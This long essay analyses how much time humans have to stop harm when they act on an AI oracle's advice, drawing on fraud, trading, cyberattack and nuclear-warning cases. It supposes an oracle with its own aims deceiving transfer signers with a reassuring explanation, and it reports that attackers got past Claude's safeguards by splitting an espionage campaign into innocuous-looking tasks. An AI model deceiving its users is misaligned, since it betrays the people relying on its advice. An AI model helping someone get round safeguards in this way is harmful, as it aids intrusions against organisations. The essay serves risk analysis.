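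Workplace fraud gives a better idea of how long noticing can take. In its 2024 report on occupational fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases from around the world. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, even though it left traces in accounts that the employer could inspect at any time. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, about three times as many as internal audits did, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

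These figures probably make detection look better than it is, because they can't include undiscovered frauds. On the other hand, someone following a mistaken answer may be easier to catch than a fraudster, because they aren't trying to hide what they are doing. Stopping a fraud after a year still prevents later losses, but if a plan did all its harm at the end of week six, noticing it after a year would be too late to prevent any of that harm.

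If tips from people nearby matter this much, an oracle could remove some of them without making any human step faster. Someone who once had to ask a chemist, a locksmith or an accountant for help can now ask a chatbot, so there is one fewer person who might become suspicious. A plan chosen to avoid notice would involve as few such people as possible. But the company that runs the oracle can see the questions, often before the user has done anything, and could report them as an accomplice might have. This makes harmful plans easier to detect when users write openly on a monitored service, but not when they run a model on their own computer, where no such company is watching.

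### Whether people notice that advice is going wrong

Users who want a good result can end a bad plan by stopping work on it, but they may not suspect that anything is wrong.

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published an experiment in which a robot led people to a meeting room. The researchers then set off a smoke alarm and sent the robot to guide the participants out. All 26 followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly only minutes earlier and so had reason to doubt its guidance.

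People who rely on a machine can miss problems it doesn't flag, and can follow its instructions despite clear evidence that they are wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Students with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two times in three, even though other instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

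Trained staff make the same mistakes over longer periods. In June 1995, the GPS antenna cable on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose within about an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and small letters on the display indicated the change. The autopilot steered by those estimates for more than 30 hours while the ship drifted off course. The officers on watch did not properly check the position against the second navigation system, and one of them mistook a buoy on the radar for the one he was expecting. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought it was.

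Comparing the two systems would have taken minutes, so the officers had more than a day to spare when the display first changed. A machine was steering, so this was a failure of supervision, not of human execution. But people carrying out an oracle's plan could easily behave like the officer with the buoy, because the plan tells them what to expect.

People sometimes abandon a system too readily after it makes mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In those experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each forecast. The ship's officers had no such feedback unless they went looking for it. People are therefore most likely to correct course when a plan produces frequent results that they can check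 against something other than the oracle, such as a second instrument or a bank statement. A user could also write down before starting which results would be a reason to stop, which would make an unexpected reading harder to explain away later.

### The price of acting early

Outsiders could gain time by acting on weaker signs, but they would then act against many people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose that 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or one in ten million, are planning an attack, and that an automated system flags 99% of the planners and one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 89 planners and about 90,000 other people. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept every flagged planner, the police would still receive the names of about 900 harmless people along with the 89 planners. These rates are invented, and real detection would probably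 be less accurate.

Whether a referral is worth making can be written as a comparison:

p × q × H > C

Here p is the chance that the user will otherwise attack, and q is the chance that a referral would prevent it. H is the harm of the attack, and C is the burden of making the referral, including any harm to the person if the alarm is false. Waiting usually raises p, because the signs become clearer, but lowers q, because less time remains. Suppose p is 1% and q is 80% when the first sign appears, and p is 50% and q is 1% on the last morning. The early referral prevents 0.8% of H on average and the late one 0.5%. But 99 out of 100 people referred early would not have attacked anyone, compared with half of those referred late.

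Those people can suffer serious harm. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unwarranted police visit can cause a user and their family. After Tumbler Ridge, it said it wanted to avoid "unintended consequences from overly broad referrals to law enforcement" (quoted in Townhall's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Mass Shooter for Violent Content*, 2026). If the Brazilian farmer is telling the truth, he lost his freedom for 54 days because of what he typed to an AI. Monitoring also affects everyone whose conversations are scanned, including people who confide in a chatbot because they don't want to tell anyone else. Some may stop asking for help, and those with something to hide may move to a model that nobody monitors.

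Without calling the police, a company can end a conversation, pause an account or contact someone the user trusts. These measures disrupt a harmless user's life much less than a police report would, so it makes sense to take them on weaker evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. Since July it has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

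Milder measures, such as alerts, still have to work in time. The non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts to see whether ChatGPT would alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The alerts often came late or not at all, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI objected that parent and teen accounts can take hours to link, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. A parent who depends on these alerts would probably not hear about a problem that begins and ends in an evening, though they might hear about one that builds up over a month.

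## Trading and payments

In trading and payments, harm can begin and end within 15 minutes. Once a person places an order or signs a transfer, the resulting losses can grow faster than anyone can work out their cause.

If the process loses money at a steady rate r, and the time needed to stop it is T, then:

loss = r × T

When people place every order themselves, r can't be very high. A clerk who mistakenly sells $1 million of shares every five minutes has sold $9 million after 45 minutes. A program that sells $1 million every second has sold $2.7 billion in that time, even if the people watching it are just as alert. Trades are also hard to reverse, because someone else owns the shares and the firm may have to pay more to buy them back.

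None of the five cases below involved an oracle, but a person could place the same kind of order or approve the same kind of transfer on an oracle's advice. The cases therefore give some idea of how much time remains to stop harm after the person acts.

### The Flash Crash, May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an American investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program sold them all in about 20 minutes. In an earlier, similar sale, the firm had entered some orders by hand and taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures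 and share trading.

The firm had set the program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs quickly resold the contracts, often to each other. This raised the volume and made the firm's program sell faster. In *The flash crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined records of individual trades and found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

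The E-Mini fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. Near the end it lost 12.75 points in roughly half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the E-Mini market. That drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading, after which the price steadied and began to recover. The firm's program kept selling for several more minutes.

Traders noticed the fall immediately, but the two regulators did not publish their explanation until the end of September. US prosecutors later also blamed a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. On the day, many firms' systems automatically stopped trading so that staff could assess the situation. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices.

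The firm's two sales show how much time human steps can add. The first took more than five hours, and the second, which the firm handed to a program, took 20 minutes, although traders were also more nervous the second time. During the slower sale, staff could see how the market was responding before they entered the next order. If an oracle had advised the firm to sell, following that advice by hand would have been much safer than using the program.

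### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital's losses on the morning of August 1, 2012 came from a human mistake made up to five days earlier. Knight, the trading firm in Gwern's argument about slow human overseers, had started installing new software on July 27. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers that sent orders to the market. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the part that stopped the code once it had filled a customer's order.

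When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending order after order. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

From 8:01, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. If staff could have recognised the problem from the first email, Knight had 89 minutes to prevent all the losses. Checking one server against the other seven would probably have taken much less time.

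Senior staff saw unusually large positions at the opening. The account that held them combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions had come from. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run the old code as well. Knight eventually stopped sending the orders, though the SEC does not explain how.

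Knight's staff spent much of the 45 minutes trying to understand the problem, but they did not need to understand it to disconnect the system. The firm had no clear guidance on when to disconnect. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have removed most of the delay caused by trying to understand the problem.

The case also shows that slow preparation may not prevent harm. Installing software on eight servers over several days is the sort of task an oracle might give people as a list of instructions. A second technician had days to check Knight's installation, but nobody was assigned to do it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

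### Citigroup, May 2022

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The same trader stopped the order.

The trader did check the order, but a data feed was down, so the software priced each unit at minus one and displayed a value of minus 58 million. The trader expected that figure for a sale of $58 million. A box then appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system let traders override. Automatic limits blocked $248 billion of the order. A last box showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, roughly 3,400 times the intended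 sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

Selling began at 8:56:40. One European share index fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes. At 9:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen, which showed an exposure of minus $800 million instead of about plus $1.1 billion, and the figure was changing fast. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

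The people whose job was to watch for such errors were slower. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had passed its duties to another desk. The trading system generated 284 alerts about large orders in the first six seconds, but that desk did not pass the alerts on. Its staff called other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling, but did not at first connect the fall to their own firm. Another team emailed about the order at 9:31, which was 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it, and followed up four hours later.

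The trader acted too late to prevent most of the fall in the market, which happened before the trader noticed anything, but in time to prevent further sales. The program had instructions to spread its sales over the rest of the day, and by 9:10 it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Automatic controls had suspended most of the remainder, but the program could still have carried out orders worth $24.6 billion. People can therefore have time to stop most of a process after releasing it if it is set to work slowly.

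The case gives less reason to rely on human approval. An extra confirmation adds a human step, but the trader entered and released the order in about two minutes, and saw one convincing number before releasing it. Someone typing in an order from an oracle could do the same. Citigroup's New York desk had used an automatic limit on the total size of such orders since 2013, and a similar limit in London would have cancelled this one. The FCA fined Citigroup's London company £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a separate penalty of £33.9 million.

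### Bybit, February 2025

The Citigroup trader had the true total on the screen before clicking "OK", but the people who approved a transfer at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025 were not shown what they were really approving. Bybit kept a large amount of the currency ether in a wallet that needed approval from several people. Three of the six authorised signers approved what looked like a legitimate transaction, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Attackers had secretly replaced it with one that gave them control of the wallet.

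The attackers then took everything in the wallet, about $1.46 billion, within 13 blocks. The Ethereum network adds a block, or batch of transactions, about every 12 seconds, so this took less than three minutes. The research firm Four Pillars dates the main transfer to 14:13 and reports that by 14:15 the attackers had removed their code from the website the signers had used. Bybit disclosed the theft the same day, but nobody had stopped it before the wallet was empty.

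Five days later the FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea and asked exchanges and other firms to block transactions from the thieves' addresses. The thieves had already converted some of the money into other currencies and spread it across thousands of addresses. Third parties could still try to recover part of it, but it was too late to prevent the theft.

The signers had a way to detect the fraud, but according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the separate device that stored their keys. They could have taken as long as they liked before signing, but had a few minutes at most afterwards.

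Requiring three people to sign added little protection because they all relied on the same false description of the transfer. An oracle with aims of its own could exploit this by giving people a harmful transfer to sign and a reassuring explanation of it. More signers would help only if some of them checked the transfer against a separate source.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank's customers, many of them technology start-ups, caused a run on the bank by asking for their money back, and no employee had to start a faulty program or approve a disguised payment. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold investments and needed to raise capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, nearly 25% of all deposits, according to California DFPI (2023), the state's financial regulator. That is an average of almost $90 million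 a minute.

Each customer needed only a few minutes to request a transfer. The regulator concluded that digital banking and social media had made the run larger and faster. Some venture capital firms had also advised the start-ups they funded to move their money, so many customers were acting on similar advice.

The bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, according to California DFPI's *Order Taking Possession* (2023). Its managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Together with the first day's requests, that would have been about 86% of deposits. The regulator closed the bank on March 10, and two days later the federal government guaranteed all its deposits.

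In this case people noticed the danger quickly, but noticing it made the run worse. Deposit insurance did not cover much of the money, so customers who saw others withdrawing had good reason to withdraw too. Anyone who waited risked losing money without saving the bank. People carrying out a plan can normally change course when they see it going wrong, but here each customer who withdrew to protect their own money added to the harm for everyone else.

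A bank run like this could follow from an oracle's answer even if the answer was honest and every user acted sensibly. One customer who moved their money on the oracle's advice would do little damage, but thousands who followed the same advice on the same morning could empty the bank, even though each of them made the transfer by hand.

### When investors share an AI's advice

Central banks worry about a similar effect in markets, which they call herding. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly similar investments and react alike in a crisis, making shocks larger. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* explains that the risk grows as firms use similar models and data, but adds that AI could reduce herding if it gave investors more personalised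 strategies.

These warnings were about the future. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. He said that if the Bank became concerned, it would usually speak to the firms first and then to regulators. That could work if firms gradually came to depend on the same model, but would probably be too slow once they had all begun to sell.

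In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of central banks and regulators from major economies, listed more closely correlated trading among AI's main risks. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities could monitor such risks. By April 2026 the Bank of England was running simulations of herding and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank was responding to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach.

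In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause several firms' operations to fail together even when their AI models differ. For example, two oracles that read the same false news report might both recommend selling.

Much of this official concern is about AI that trades, whereas an oracle leaves the trading to people. This should help, because people ask at different times and some ignore the answer. Suppose 1,000 fund managers each sell a particular share on one day in 20, independently, so that 50 sell on an average day. If they all consult the same oracle and it recommends selling, all 1,000 may sell. AI agents could all sell within the same second. If the managers spread their sales evenly over five trading days, 200 would sell each day. This is still four times the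 usual number, but other investors would have time to decide whether to buy at the lower price, and the company running the oracle could correct a bad answer.

Relying on people to carry out an oracle's answers leaves time to stop harm only if they don't all act at once. Frightened customers of Silicon Valley Bank rushed to withdraw their money within days, and investors who see a price falling may rush to sell too.

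### Financial decisions that take weeks

Much of finance is slower. A company that asks an oracle which rival to buy still has to inspect the rival's accounts, negotiate a price, raise the money and persuade its board. Shareholders and regulators may also have to agree. Lawyers and lenders see the plan before any money moves, and they have their own reasons to look for problems. The final payment may take seconds, but the company can abandon the purchase at any point before it commits.

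Lending and long-term investment usually leave time to stop harm as well. A bank can ask a borrower for more documents before it pays out a loan. A pension fund that plans to change its investments over a year can stop after the first quarter if the results look wrong. An oracle might shorten the analysis behind these decisions, but it can't make the other parties agree. Most of this time is lost if the fund lets a trading program make the whole change in an afternoon.

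Silicon Valley Bank's earlier history shows that time alone is not enough to stop harm. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and rising interest rates later reduced the value of its investments. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, found that examiners had identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. The bank failed before they had finished lowering its rating for that risk. Supervisors had more than two years to deal with the weakness before the run, which left them about a day to respond. The Federal Reserve judged its own supervision "too deliberative".

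### The five cases compared

| Case | What people did | How fast most of the harm came | When someone noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures | Under 5 minutes for the steepest fall in futures | Immediately, but the official explanation took months | An automatic five-second pause halted the fall in futures |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Missed one of eight servers when installing software | About 45 minutes | At the opening, after staff had overlooked 97 emails | Knight stopped sending orders |
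| Citigroup, 2022 | Typed an amount into the wrong field and overrode warnings | About 5 minutes for the market fall, 14 for the sales | After about 10 minutes | The trader cancelled the order |
| Bybit, 2025 | Approved a transfer that the screen misdescribed | Within minutes | The same day, too late to stop the theft | The thieves had emptied the wallet |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Asked to withdraw deposits, many at once | 8 hours for $42 billion of requests | The same day, which encouraged more withdrawals | The regulator closed the bank the next day |

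## Cyber operations

Breaking into an organisation's computers usually takes much longer than the trading failures did, but the damage can come just as suddenly. Intruders first choose a target and learn who works there and what software it uses, which can take months. They then get in, often through one employee's computer or a flaw in a program, and spread to other machines until they reach something valuable. The harm comes last, and may take minutes if thieves are emptying an account or a year if spies are copying documents.

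The person at the keyboard normally wants the harm, so stopping it depends on third parties, such as the target's security staff, the company that runs the AI, or firms that handle stolen money. An intruder who relies on an oracle has to type each command and report the result. The person's slowness changes the outcome only if:

time available with an agent ≤ time needed < time available with a person

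Suppose an attack carried out by an agent would leave defenders three minutes to respond, and one carried out by a person would leave them 30. Security staff who need 15 minutes would stop only the person's attack. Staff who need two hours would stop neither, and software that responds within a minute would stop both.

### When a person types what the AI suggests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the research organisation RAND to test how much AI advice helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, half of whom could use leading AI models. The AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole simulated attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. Novices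 who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and participants with a technical background 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

The AI helped novices most with the first questions, so it may do more to get people started than to speed up the rest of the work. It refused some requests from half of the people with access, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

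Typing is only part of what slows people down. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour contest in which students solved security puzzles with an AI assistant, while autonomous agents tried the same puzzles. The best agent outscored all but one of the human teams in about a fifth of the time. Asking poor questions or leaving out information the AI needed often held the teams back. As the contest went on, they handed more of the work to the AI, although many had planned to work alongside it.

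Removing people seems to save little time on tasks that are hard for the AI. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes an agent built to remove the bottleneck in an earlier system, which relied on people to run its suggestions. Over 54 puzzles, the agent was 799 times as fast as human experts on the very easy ones but only about as fast on the hardest. The experts worked in their own way rather than typing in an AI's advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the time lost to typing.

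These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved since. AISI later found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network by itself, the first model to do so, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Better models also give better advice, but agents gain more from them because a person still has to type the advice.

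### When the AI acts and a person approves

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In cases Anthropic had described a few months earlier, people still directed the operations closely.

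People intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each intrusion, according to Anthropic. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to using them, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human part took two to ten minutes. The human share of the total time was about 3% if both took their shortest times, and 4% if both took their longest.

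By Amdahl's law, removing those people would therefore have made the operation at most about 4% faster, not counting any time Claude spent waiting for them. The attackers had little to gain from full automation, and they also needed somebody to check Claude's results because it sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work. But these human steps gave the targets almost no extra time.

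Typing every command by hand would have been much slower. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. A hypothetical agent running two commands a second would finish 3,000 in 25 minutes. A person who takes 30 seconds to copy each command and report the result would need 25 hours, or about three working days. A skilled person would need fewer commands and could automate the routine ones, so the real gap is probably smaller.

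Because the person is slow, one team can also attack fewer organisations. Claude worked on several targets at once and tracked each separately. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an agent that could pursue several weaknesses in parallel beat nine of ten professionals in a test on a university network of about 8,000 computers. The number of targets may not matter to any one company under attack, but it matters to a government that has to help 30 of them.

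But speed can also expose an attacker. Anthropic's report says that the campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Someone who asks an oracle a few questions an hour looks much more like a student or a system administrator, so the AI company may take longer to notice. After detecting this campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected.

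### How fast intruders spread and how late organisations notice

The usual figures for spread and discovery come from companies that sell security services and describe the incidents those companies see. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals took 29 minutes on average in 2025 to move from the first computer they broke into to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

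Organisations usually take far longer than that to notice an intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, the median time from entry to discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. About half the organisations first found the evidence themselves, and the rest learned of it from someone else.

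If relying on an oracle made an intruder take ten times as long to spread as CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, the intruder would need almost five hours. An organisation that takes 14 days to notice an intruder would still be about two weeks too late to prevent the spread. The extra hours would help an organisation whose staff watch alerts around the clock and can disconnect a computer within an hour or two.

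Spies often work slowly on purpose, because unusual activity attracts attention. Some intruders in Mandiant's investigations stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep records of activity for only 90 days. Having people carry out an oracle's answers is little disadvantage to these attackers, who would not want to work at an AI agent's full speed anyway. Defenders have months to act, but they need most of that time to notice the intrusion.

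Mandiant also describes a human delay that has almost disappeared. In some crimes, one group breaks in and passes its access to another, which does the damage. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so nobody has to arrange a sale afterwards. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant did not regard AI as the direct cause of most breaches that year, so criminals seem to have cut this delay largely by organising their work differently.

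### Flaws and patches

When a software maker announces a flaw, attackers try to use it before organisations install the fix, or patch. The best government figures date from 2021, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that, of the flaws attackers were known to exploit, 42% were used on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days, as quoted in *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* (2026). Attackers were known to exploit only about 4% of all flaws. Mandiant's more recent estimate is that attackers first use a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch is available.

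Patching is slower. Verizon found that the median time organisations took to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws faster and let them postpone fixing less risky ones. Agencies must now fix the most urgent flaws within three days, whereas the earlier rules allowed 15 days for the most critical. A CISA official told CyberScoop that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

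Relying on people to carry out an oracle's answers best protects organisations that already patch quickly. If an agent could turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack in one day, and a person following an oracle needed five, an agency that patches in three days would stop the person but not the agent. An organisation that takes 43 days would stop neither. If attackers knew about the flaw a week before the patch, even the agency would be too late to stop the person.

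### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after months of preparation. The FBI attributed the attack to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also blamed for the Bybit theft. North Korea denied involvement. Binance's account, published five days later, lets us examine when someone could have stopped the attack.

In June, an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this, replaced the computer and changed the login details, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). But the hackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team, which Binance couldn't undo.

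In September, someone pretending to recruit for another company interviewed a second engineer and asked him to download an assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malicious code that the company's security tools missed. According to The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*, the hackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool on October 20 to take control of two wallet engineers' machines. Nine days later, they began withdrawing the money.

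So there were signs during the slow phase, and Binance recognised the first one as an attack at least 121 days before the theft. It responded to the compromised computer. It also reported blocking 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and staff who deal with dozens of such attempts have little reason to treat one they have apparently stopped as the start of something larger.

The September download was harder to notice. The engineer thought he was interviewing for a job, so he didn't know he was carrying out a step of the hackers' plan, and people looking for another job may not want to tell their employer. If Binance had discovered the intrusion 14 days after the download, the median time in Mandiant's data, it would still have had at least 15 days to respond. If the 14 days had started on October 20, Binance would have discovered the intrusion five days too late.

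Once the withdrawals began, the hackers moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. Their last transfer came nearly four hours after the first, but KJZZ's *A Binance engineer thought he was interviewing for a job* (2026) reports that the theft may have taken only about 20 minutes. Both timings could be right if most of the money left early. The loss would average about $26 million a minute over four hours, or about $315 million a minute over 20 minutes. Binance noticed the large transfers and tried to stop withdrawals during the theft.

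Outsiders partly made up for Binance's delay. Cryptocurrency issuers and other partners helped to freeze close to $3 billion within the first day, a little under half the total, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) describes how the hackers spent the following days moving the rest through thousands of apparently automated transfers. Anyone trying to block them by hand would have fallen behind.

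### Which stages leave time

The table gives a judgement for an intruder who types in an oracle's advice step by step, assuming that defenders are as fast as the figures above suggest.

| Stage | Effect of typing by hand | Time margin for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Small for one target, because the intruder often has to wait for other people to reply. Large if there are many targets | Often positive, if someone connects the weak signs |
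| Entry through an announced flaw | May add days | Positive for organisations that patch within days, negative for most others |
| Spread to other computers | May add hours | Negative for most organisations, positive for those that respond within an hour or two |
| Copying documents in secret | Small, because spies often choose to go slowly | Positive only if someone notices before the spies have most of what they want |
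| Theft or destruction | Large if each transfer or deletion needs a person | Usually negative once a program does the work |

Relying on a person to carry out an oracle's answers helps defenders most while the intruder is spreading through a network, the one stage where hours matter and a person is much slower than an agent. The delay helps only if the organisation can act within those hours. During preparation, defenders may have months whether the intruder uses an oracle or an agent, so they gain more from recognising an early sign than from slowing the intruder down.

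### When the oracle writes the program

If an intruder asks the oracle for a finished program, writing and testing it may take weeks, but the target's staff can't see that work because it happens on the intruder's own computer. The program can then run as fast as an agent, and the intruder can start it against 1,000 organisations as easily as against one.

Unlike an agent, a prepared program stops or fails when it meets something its author did not expect, and the person then has to ask the oracle what to do. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, even agents did badly when their tools could not adapt to surprises. If a program failed five times and each repair took 20 minutes, the defenders would gain an hour and 40 minutes, and each failure might also set off an alarm.

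Careful preparation reduces these surprises. According to IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026), the hackers controlled the wallet engineers' computers for nine days before they used a script to start the theft. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026), citing early analyses, reports that they also set up a program that took any new money arriving in one of the accounts, without anyone having to trigger each withdrawal.

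The company that runs the oracle may be the only outsider able to read such a program before it starts, and it can refuse to supply the code. But the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's safeguards partly by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. An intruder could likewise ask an oracle for a program in pieces and assemble them where the company can't see.

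## Crisis response: war, nuclear warning and disasters

In a crisis, the event sets the deadline. A company that suspects an intruder can disconnect its computers and investigate, but nobody can ask a hurricane or an incoming missile to wait. People can respond sooner by checking less, or they can check properly and risk responding too late. A simple subtraction gives the time they have to check the advice they receive:

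time to check = time until the deadline − time to carry out the response

If a town needs 48 hours to evacuate and gets 72 hours' warning of a storm, officials have a day to check the forecast. With 50 hours' warning they have two hours, and with 40 they have none. When nobody can call a response back once it starts, as with a missile launch, officials can stop a mistaken one only during the time they have to check.

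### Minutes for a nuclear decision

Long-range missiles fly between Russia and the United States in less than 30 minutes, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. In 1979 the United States adopted a policy of being able to launch its land-based missiles before an attack could destroy them, according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks. Every step from the first warning to the launch therefore has to fit within that time.

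In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, a satellite detects the hot plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch. Crews then assess the signal and report it upwards, and commanders brief the president on the options. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

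| Step | Minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flight between Russia and the United States | Less than 30 | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Satellite detection | About 1 | Global Zero |
| President's review and decision | Less than 10 | Congressional Research Service |
| Launch of land-based missiles | 2, or at least 5 | Nuclear Threat Initiative; War on the Rocks |
| Launch of submarine missiles | 12 | Nuclear Threat Initiative |

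If the missiles are land-based and the president takes the full ten minutes, at most 14 to 17 minutes remain for assessing the warning, finding the president and holding the briefing. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast can leave much less time. On October 3, 1979, a warning system wrongly detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

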